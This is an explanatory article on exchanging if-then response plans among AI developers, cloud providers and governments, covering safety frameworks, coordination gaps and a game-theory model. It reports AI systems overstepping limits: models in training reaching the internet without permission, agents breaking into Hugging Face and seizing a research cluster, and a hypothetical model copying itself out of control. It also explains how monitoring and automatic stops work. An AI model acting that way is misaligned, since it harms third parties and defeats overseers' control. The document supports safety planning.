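# Exchanging if-then response plans among AI developers and regulators

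## What is being proposed, and the commitments it builds on

Exchanging if-then response plans is a proposed way to prepare for serious accidents and misuse involving advanced AI. The companies that build the most capable AI models already publish promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". Under the proposal, they would also write plans for what to do if those precautions failed. Each plan would state which events would make the company act, who would judge the evidence, which actions the company would take and with what resources. Before any crisis, the companies would share these plans with one another and with governments, cloud companies that rent out computing power, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Those organizations would share their own plans in return.

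Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam named the practice note-exchange in a 2026 position paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper draws on theory and the experience of other industries, and reports no experiment, pilot or simulation of the exchange itself. Mengesha starts from the commitments that developers already make and argues that these commitments stop too early.

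### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The "if" part is the trigger, which he calls a tripwire.

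Karnofsky's main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. By standing in for an expert adviser, such a model would greatly increase the number of people able to build such a weapon. Under the proposed commitment, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person trying to get the advice out of it. The developer may also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because a model's refusals come from training, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

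Finding out whether a model has reached the trigger is hard. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and compare how many in each group made and released a weapon. Developers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology, on the reasoning that a model that does badly on these could hardly replace an expert. But a good score does not prove that the model could guide a real attempt, so some developers leave a margin by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near.

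Karnofsky gives two reasons for adopting such commitments. First, they serve as a trial run for regulation. Companies voluntarily try out tests and safeguards, learn which are practical, and build agreement around rules that a government could later enforce. Second, they help companies plan. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years can work out what must be ready by then and hire accordingly. Neither reason requires people to agree on how close the danger is. Someone who thinks it is imminent can expect real safeguards soon, while a sceptic can expect the company to run some tests and do little else. Mengesha's proposal relies on the same feature, since actors who will never agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell one another what they would do if they saw one coming.

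### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers publish their if-then commitments in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and which safeguards the results require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company published its framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

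METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included six companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework but had not yet done so, among them Mistral in France and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, in China. The following summer, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. An exchange limited to companies with frameworks would therefore exclude every Chinese developer in the index.

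California, New York and Illinois now legally require the largest AI developers to publish their frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The states leave most of the content to the companies. California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe how it sets its thresholds, but the law does not set the thresholds. The title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) summarises this approach, in which the state trusts the company to design its own risk management and gives public bodies the power to check what the company claims.

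The twelve frameworks METR counted share many elements. Nine define capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. All twelve describe safeguards on release, and eleven describe protection for model weights. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Nine specify when or how often the company will test its models, though only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. All twelve include some arrangement for accountability, and the more detailed ones name a body that takes part in decisions, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

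However, a named body does not always make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, according to the Future of Life Institute, and it is unclear who besides the executives could stop a release at Google DeepMind. The "then" part can also be vague. When Karnofsky compared the early policies in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had tied specific safeguards to specific capability levels, while Google DeepMind had listed options to choose from case by case.

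There is some evidence that the if-then form changes what companies do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because a model had set off an early warning or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. The report calls the overall effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain, since few outsiders have checked whether companies comply and no standard audit exists. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the content of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Criteria from industries with decades of accidents behind them are a severe test for documents that were at most two years old, but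 a median of 18% still means that the frameworks leave out a lot.

The documents also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. An outsider planning around it would have had to reread it several times this year.

### The coordination gap

Mengesha does not dispute that the frameworks contain clear triggers. The complaint is that the triggers face inwards. They govern what one company does with its own model, one type of hazard at a time, and nearly everything they set in motion (more tests, tighter security, a delayed release) is meant to stop harm from occurring. Mengesha lists cases that fall outside this pattern:

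- a cyberattack that spreads until it disables safety systems in biological laboratories;
- AI agents that commit crimes, or help with them, on a large scale;
- a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody can say how dangerous it is;
- serious psychological harm that builds up among vulnerable people who talk to a model for a long time.

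Mengesha's claim that current frameworks have no explicit trigger or response protocol for any of these is slightly too sweeping for the rules now in force. The safety protocols that CSIS compared must at least include ways to intervene rapidly when risk becomes unacceptable, and many of the regimes require developers to report serious incidents. But these duties fall on each developer separately, so a cloud company or a ministry cannot learn from them what the developer would do next, nor can the developer learn what to expect from the company or ministry.

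The second step of the argument is that prevention will sometimes fail. AI now runs in a system so large and tangled that even precautions that work 99% of the time would let some failures through. This premise needs less defending than the others. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that in the year after California passed its law, AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Mengesha asks where additional effort would do the most good, given that some failures will happen. This is not an argument for less prevention, which Mengesha accepts still deserves priority where the risk is to human survival.

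Once prevention has failed, no single actor can manage the consequences. In the case of the model that copies itself out, the developer knows best what the model can do. A cloud company may own the machines it runs on and be able to switch them off, but may not know which customers would lose service. A regulator may have the power to order a shutdown but no way to find the right machines. A grid operator has to decide whether to disconnect some of its systems in the meantime, and the right choice depends on what the other three are about to do. (Mengesha names these kinds of actor but does not work through a case; the division of labour here is an illustration.) Each may have a sensible plan, but the plans may duplicate one another, conflict, or all rely on a step that nobody intends to take. At present, the people in charge would discover this during the emergency, when they discussed their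 plans for the first time. Mengesha calls this lack of shared preparation the coordination gap.

The final step of the argument is that the gap persists because preparation for failure is a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they contribute. The burden falls on whoever slows development, narrows a release or keeps staff and equipment on standby. Each firm does better by leaving this to others, so firms as a group prepare too little. Mengesha adds some less familiar reasons. A company that has not said what it would do keeps its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Usable triggers take work to write and continuous work to maintain, because somebody has to collect the data that would set them off. Badly set triggers either raise false alarms, which erode credibility and bring pressure to relax the standard, or miss real problems, which lets harm accumulate.

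Other industries built their joint procedures over decades, usually after a disaster forced them to. Mengesha thinks this approach is unacceptable for AI because the technology moves too fast and its failures could be too severe.

The account of why firms prepare too little is persuasive, but it also gives reason to doubt the remedy. A company that gains from keeping its intentions unclear will be as reluctant to show a plan as it was to write one, and if pressed it can write a vague one. Mengesha lists deliberate vagueness among the failures that any scheme must survive, and replies that the scheme should be judged against the present situation. Even a partial exchange, the argument goes, would reduce uncertainty among those willing to take part, and institutions would learn more from a flawed arrangement now than from a perfect one later. This is a reasonable defence of trying, but it gives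 less support to the paper's description of note-exchange as "the cheapest form of coordination capacity available". Mengesha doesn't estimate the cost, and the paper's list of what good triggers require suggests that it would not be trivial.

According to Mengesha, closing the gap would take three changes in current practice. The most important is that actors should reveal their decision process along with their triggers: how they would weigh the evidence, which trade-offs they would accept, and how a signal would lead to action. A reader who knows only that a company will "respond" at a certain test score knows very little about what the company will do.

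Some triggers should be based on harm measured in the outside world. Nearly all current triggers depend on tests of the model, which might never detect, for instance, a gradual rise in psychological harm among users.

The last change is to build on existing institutions. Some government bodies already use robust decision making, which tests policies against hundreds of possible futures to find the conditions under which the policies fail. Mengesha sees these bodies' work as a template. A public registry would collect and compare the plans.

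### How note-exchange differs from sharing, reporting and response

Note-exchange differs from the ways AI companies and governments already share safety information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three practices in its title. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum argues that people who confuse the three practices design each one badly. The first three rows below follow the Forum's definitions, and the last follows Mengesha.

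| Practice | When | Who tells whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually a company to an authority | Official awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once somebody has identified an incident | Depends on the case; the affected developer's own teams lead | Containment, repair and recovery |
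| Note-exchange | Before any incident | Developers, cloud and infrastructure companies and governments, to one another | Knowing how the others would decide and act |

A single case can involve all four. If a developer discovers a new way around its model's safeguards and warns its competitors, it is sharing information. If a criminal then uses the method to cause serious harm, the law may require the developer to notify a state agency, which is incident reporting. Blocking the method, closing the criminal's accounts and repairing the damage are incident response. Note-exchange would have happened months earlier, when the developer showed the others how much harm it would tolerate before withdrawing the model and who would make that decision.

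Note-exchange thus resembles information sharing in its timing and incident response in its subject. The Forum recommends that organisations write response playbooks and test them in advance, and such a playbook already contains most of a response plan. The missing step is showing it to others, because the sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but not what each company would do about them.

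The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can expose them to reporting duties. The same problem probably applies to response plans, since a company that expects a regulator to hold it to every line has a reason to write a shorter and vaguer plan.

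## What a response plan contains beyond its trigger

In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had dealt with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff noticed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. That account covers most parts of a response, but OpenAI wrote it afterwards. A response plan would have stated in advance how bad the behaviour must be to justify a pause, who could order the pause, and which tests the model must pass before staff could use it again.

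The contents that Mengesha lists for a filed plan are thresholds, actions and resources. Oddly, the list omits the decision process, which the same paper puts first among the things to reveal. Adding the decision process, and the practical details that other organisations would need, gives eleven fields. (The breakdown is an elaboration of Mengesha's list.)

| Field | Content | What another actor cannot predict without it |
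|---|---|---|
| Signal | The observations that could start a response, such as a test result, a monitoring alert or an outside tip | Whether its own warning would count |
| Threshold | How serious the event must be | Whether a small case would bring any reaction |
| Standard of evidence | How sure the decision-makers must be | Whether they would act on suspicion or wait for proof |
| Decision-maker and deadline | Who decides, who can overrule them, and by when | Whom to call, and whether an answer will take minutes or weeks |
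| Options | The measures under consideration, including fallbacks | What happens if the preferred measure fails |
| Trade-offs | The costs and risks the actor would accept | How the actor would decide in a case the plan does not cover |
| Action | The steps, in order | What will happen to services it relies on |
| Resources | The staff, money and computing power on standby | Whether the actor can carry out the steps, and for how long |
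| Notification | Whom the actor tells, what and when | When it will hear, and from whom |
| End | The condition for returning to normal | How long the disruption will last |
| Dependencies | The steps that somebody else must take | What others are counting on it to do |

Two plans with the same trigger can lead to action days apart. Suppose two developers both promise to withdraw a model if criminals use it to attack hospitals. Developer A acts within an hour on a credible suspicion, while Developer B waits for confirmation and then gives a committee a week to decide. A hospital that expected Developer B to move as fast as Developer A would leave its systems exposed for most of that week. To anticipate the delay, the hospital would need to know Developer B's standard of evidence and deadline as well as its trigger.

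Stating trade-offs in a plan also helps because real events seldom match the scenario the plan was written for. If a cloud company has written that it would rather cut off an innocent customer than host an attack, others can guess how it will behave in a case its plan doesn't mention, which they couldn't do from a list of triggers and actions alone.

### What the current frameworks cover

The main examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025; and the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has published a good deal about its procedures since releasing version 2.

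All three companies define thresholds. Anthropic has four: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with new types, AI systems that could carry out sabotage in sensitive settings, and the automation of research. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds for models that may be approaching them.

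Standards of evidence are harder to find. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry call instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is under control. Within Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement, but outsiders don't know what would persuade them.

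Readers have to infer OpenAI's standard from its conduct. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* firmly concluded that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI therefore acted on a possibility more than three weeks before it was sure. A reader could reasonably expect it to do the same next time, but one case is weak evidence for a rule.

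The frameworks are more specific about who decides. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must both approve. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes trial testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Under Google DeepMind's framework, once a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council will review and approve a "response plan". Outsiders can therefore learn who would approve a plan without being able to read the plan itself.

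A response plan can also set deadlines, but those in Anthropic's policy mostly concern documents. The company will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. Neither deadline would help a cloud company facing an urgent incident. Anthropic does have a faster response outside the policy. Fortune (2026) reported on a tool that automatically blocks anything resembling an escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's August post sets a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert, after which staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false.

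Anthropic explains trade-offs mainly in retrospect. It promises to state in each Risk Report whether, and why, the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not list. These commitments give outsiders little basis for predicting what the company will do. This became clear in September 2026, when it disclosed a pause that the policy neither required nor ruled out. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had argued earlier that it saw no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards held. It then disclosed that it had paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the isolation of its tests.

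The published figures on resources cover what companies have already committed. OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model runs being monitored, and Fortune reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. Other organisations cannot learn from either figure what the company keeps in reserve for an emergency.

OpenAI has published deadlines for publicly disclosing model misbehaviour. It aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases take longer and have no deadline, although they usually involve other organisations and are the most likely to affect people outside OpenAI. According to a Beijing News report (罗, 2026, *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*), Australia's prime minister complained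 that OpenAI had waited until September to report that one of its agents had entered a system connected with the national health insurance scheme in June.

Dependencies are the field that Anthropic's policy covers least. It does not assign any step in an emergency to a cloud company, an infrastructure operator or a government. Outside reviewers comment on certain Risk Reports, and for new types of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic promises to develop recommendations for early detection and response and share them with policymakers. That promise comes closest to note-exchange, but the recommendations concern what governments should do, and nobody sends a plan back. Competitors are the outsiders whose behaviour most affects Anthropic's commitments.

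### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development.

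An appendix lists three conditional commitments, two of which can require delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
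- If all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list does not cover the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic gives this same situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It might still pause, but others cannot rely on it to do so.

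OpenAI was more direct when it updated its framework in April 2025. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Mengesha regards such clauses as the right kind of mechanism used for the wrong purpose. They are public and conditional, and they take other actors into account, but they relax a commitment. The missing fields also matter more here than elsewhere. Anthropic will judge its competitors' safety measures "as far as we can tell", and admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. If two companies have such clauses and each underestimates the other's safeguards, both could lower their own without either intending to go first. Seeing each other's plans would make that mistake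 less likely, if the plans were honest.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

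The threshold covers two cases. In one, models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the other, Anthropic would "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast, making as much progress in one year as they otherwise would in two. In the footnote's example, models that normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure would instead improve about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the new rate with both the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research and the rate it would expect without AI's help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

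The important words for anyone waiting on this trigger are "or expect". A government that knew only that Anthropic would react to a doubling in the pace of progress would have looked for a measured doubling, and might have assumed it had time until one appeared. If it had also known the standard of evidence, it would have known that the announcement could come before a measured doubling. But the policy does not specify how confident the expectation must be, how far off the doubling may be or whose forecast counts, so even a careful reader could not have predicted that the announcement would come in November.

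Five days before the filing, METR had published measured evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole, which well-specified tasks may not represent. Two organisations looking at much the same facts could therefore describe the trigger differently, one as a forecast and the other as something close to an observation.

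The rest of the plan matters to outsiders as much as the trigger, because news that a leading company has met its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" sounds like an emergency. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and an outside review of the published risk assessment. It does not automatically stop any training. A delay would come only through the conditional commitments in the appendix, which depend partly on whether Anthropic believes it has a clear lead, and outsiders cannot see that. The appendix applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, but the company met the threshold because of future models. Anthropic decides how soon those models must arrive for the commitments to begin.

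### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI's August procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an activity to continue after a highest-priority alert. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune described this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's post indicates that a person would carry it out.

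On 20 September neither worked as planned. A model in training got a limited connection to the outside, although its task did not permit live internet access. According to 罗, OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop in its emergency plan failed. Staff were confused about whether to pause, and somebody shut the activity down by hand after two and a half hours. A separate monitoring system that should have detected the unusual traffic did not cover that training environment. The August procedure had assigned the decision to three teams without naming one person to make it. It is unclear whether this contributed to the confusion, but an outside reader could have pointed out this kind of weakness in August.

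The larger response was to pause training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI announced the pause on 26 September and said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model's greater persistence on tasks came with too much unauthorised behaviour. Its condition for resuming training gave outsiders no test and no date, so a supplier of computing power, or a competitor deciding whether to pause as well, could not have told whether OpenAI would resume in days or months. OpenAI published a fuller account of the new protections, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended.

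The procedures published since then fill in several fields. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its safeguards into research, staff use and release stages, with a review required before a model moves from one to the next. Training now takes place offline, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

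An outsider can plan around a figure of 35 seconds much more easily than around the word "confident". But the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, and on 20 September most of the two and a half hours passed before anybody successfully stopped the job. The automatic stop is therefore the more relevant fix, if it works this time.

### One scenario, three plans

Mengesha's example of a model that escapes but cannot improve itself is a good test of what the extra fields add. Suppose a developer finds signs that a copy of its model is running on computers that an unknown customer rents from a cloud provider. Nobody knows whether there are other copies or how dangerous they are. The plans below are invented, and so are the times in them. With triggers and a general promise of action only, they might read:

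- **Developer:** If a copy of our model runs outside our control, we will contain it and notify the authorities.
- **Cloud provider:** If a customer runs stolen software on our machines, we will suspend the account.
- **Government agency:** If a developer reports that it has lost control of a model, we will investigate and secure the evidence.

These plans look compatible, and a reader might think them complementary. In full, they could look like this:

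| Field | Developer | Cloud provider | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Monitoring alert or outside tip | Complaint from a verified company | Formal report from a developer |
| Threshold | One copy outside its control | Any stolen software | A potentially dangerous model that its developer cannot shut down |
| Standard of evidence | More likely than not | Complaint plus a quick check of the account | Written confirmation from the developer |
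| Decision-maker and deadline | Head of security, one hour | Duty manager, 15 minutes | Duty official, four hours |
| Options | Shut the copy down at once, or watch it to find others | Suspend the account, or restrict it | Preserve evidence, order a shutdown, or warn the public |
| Trade-offs | Will let one copy run for 12 hours if this helps to find the rest | Would rather cut off an innocent customer than host an attack | Will accept delay to get evidence that stands up in court |
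| Action | Trace all copies through the customer's records, then request a simultaneous shutdown | Suspend the account and erase the machines within an hour | Order the provider to preserve the machines and release the records |
| Resources | 20 engineers for two weeks | The normal night shift | Three technical staff |
| Notification | Provider at once; agency within 24 hours, after confirming the facts | The customer | Other governments, after issuing its order |
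| End | No sign of any copy for 30 days | Machines erased | Developer certifies that no copies remain |
| Dependencies | Provider keeps the machines running and releases the records | Legal order before it releases any records | Developer's report; intact machines |

Under these plans, the developer calls the provider and asks for the customer's records. The provider's duty manager checks the account and suspends it within 15 minutes, but cannot release the records without a legal order. Only the agency can issue one, and the developer does not plan to contact the agency until it has confirmed the facts, which could take until the next day. The provider erases the machines within about an hour and a quarter of the call. If the developer and the agency each use all the time their plans allow, the order to preserve the machines arrives 28 hours after the call, more than a day after they were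 erased.

Although everyone followed a sensible plan, the developer has lost its best means of finding other copies, and the agency has lost its evidence. The agency may also never end its response, because it is waiting for the developer to certify something the developer can no longer check.

Some of this would be easy to fix in advance. The developer could call the agency when it calls the provider, and the agency could accept a provisional report and keep a draft order ready. The provider could disconnect the machines from the network and store their contents before erasing anything, though it would lose some rent. The two companies would still disagree about whether to keep the copy running. The developer wants it to run while it looks for other copies, and the provider refuses to host an attack for 12 hours. Exchanging plans would let them argue about this before the model escapes,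 though it cannot settle which of them is right. Because the case is invented, it shows only that such a clash is possible, not how often real plans would conflict.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A real case from July 2026 involved neither an escaped copy nor a published set of plans, but it did involve two companies responding to parts of the same event. During internal tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for which outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to check the company's understanding:

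- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw AI agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they were supposed to do.
- **5 July:** OpenAI's security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The leaders in charge did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. The team repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and testing resumed.
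- **10–12 July:** Agents found login credentials for Hugging Face, entered its systems and widened their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving its own systems. Staff began to stop the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement.

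Hugging Face went public about the attack three days before OpenAI noticed the activity, four days before OpenAI connected it to the attack and five days before OpenAI told Hugging Face. In the meantime, Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the tests that the attack came from. The agents were also still operating inside OpenAI, and by 19 July they had gained full control of a research cluster.

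In OpenAI's account, the investigation began with the alert about its own systems, not with Hugging Face's disclosure. A fuller plan could have committed OpenAI to checking its own tests whenever another company reported an intrusion that might involve AI agents. OpenAI might then have found the connection on 16 or 17 July. If Hugging Face had seen that plan, it would also have known whom to ask. Every other developer running such tests would need a similar plan, since on 16 July an outsider had no obvious way to tell whose agents were responsible.

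Exchanging plans would have gained a few days at most. It would not have prevented the intrusion, which began several days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The best chance to prevent it came in late May, when one team at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, and depended on that team's observations reaching the people who handled the outage in July.

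## How knowing another actor's plan changes a decision

Reading another company's plan is useful only if it leads the reader to act differently. With another company's plan, for example, Hugging Face would have known whom to call. A competitor's plan can also matter to a developer deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model, even though the developer has its own tests and policy, because it loses far more by holding back if competitors carry on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, can show when learning a competitor's plan would change the decision.

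### A game with two developers

Suppose Developers A and B have each built a model that may be dangerous. Each must either hold its model back or continue towards release, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives A's payoffs on an invented scale where higher is better. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| | B holds | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10 | 0 |
| **A continues** | 7 | 5 |

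If both pause, the danger falls and neither loses customers to the other. If only A pauses, A loses customers while the public faces much the same danger from B's model. If only A continues, it wins customers but may cause a disaster. If both continue, they split the market and both add to the risk.

These payoffs make an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to. If A is sure what B will do, A does best by doing the same. Holding gives A 10 rather than 7 if B holds, and continuing gives A 5 rather than 0 if B continues.

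Usually A is not sure. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold:

- Holding gives A an expected payoff of 10*p*.
- Continuing gives A 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which equals 5 + 2*p*.

Holding is better for A when 10*p* > 5 + 2*p*, so *p* must be above 5/8, or 62.5%. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold, A continues, even though it would prefer that both hold. At 65%, A holds. A small change in what A believes about B can therefore reverse A's decision even if A's own tests, values and policy stay the same.

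The requirement gets stricter with more competitors. Suppose A has four, their choices are independent, and any one of them continuing would remove the benefit of holding. The probability that all four hold must then exceed 62.5%, so A needs to be about 89% sure of each. A single developer that publishes no plan could keep the other four from holding.

A also has to consider what B knows, because B too will hold only if it is confident enough about A. If B has sent its plan to A but has seen nothing in return, B may not hold, and A should allow for that. This is a reason to exchange plans in both directions and to make sure each side knows the other has read its plan.

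### Clear and ambiguous triggers

Suppose developers A and B have published the same trigger: they will hold back any model that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon. If testers watch the model explain every step correctly, the case is clear, and A might put the probability that B will hold at 90%. A then expects a value of 9 from holding and 6.8 from continuing, so the published trigger is enough for A to choose holding.

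In an ambiguous case, the model passes the quick tests, but a longer laboratory trial is inconclusive. A knows B's trigger but not B's standard of evidence. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will hold if B acts on suspicion, and a 20% chance if B waits for proof. A has no idea which standard B uses, so it averages the two and gets 50%. Holding is then worth 5 and continuing is worth 6, so A continues.

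Suppose B has also disclosed how it would decide. If B acts on suspicion, A holds, because holding is worth 8 and continuing 6.6. If B waits for proof, A continues, because holding is worth 2 and continuing 5.4. The trigger is the same in both cases, so A needs to know B's decision process to make the better choice.

A cautious B gains even more from disclosure than A does. While A is in the dark and continues, B's expected payoff is only 1, since B will probably hold alone. Once A knows about B's caution and holds too, B's payoff rises to 9.4. A developer that means to be careful therefore has a selfish reason to say so in detail. (All these probabilities are illustrations. With different ones, the trigger might settle the ambiguous case too, or the decision process might settle nothing.)

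Ambiguous cases have been common in practice. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that its capability thresholds had been far less clear than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but said that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies to act.

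The wording of a trigger can be ambiguous. In February, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy page that it meant the pace of capabilities. A competitor that had assumed it meant researcher productivity would have expected Anthropic to act at the wrong time.

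### When continuing alone pays more

Disclosure helps in this game because each developer would rather hold if the other does. Suppose the reward for continuing alone is 12 instead of 7, perhaps because the first company to release will dominate the market. Continuing then gives A 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 7*p*. Holding gives 10*p*, which is higher only if *p* is above 5/3. No probability can be that high, so A continues whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 5, when each would have got 10 if both had held.

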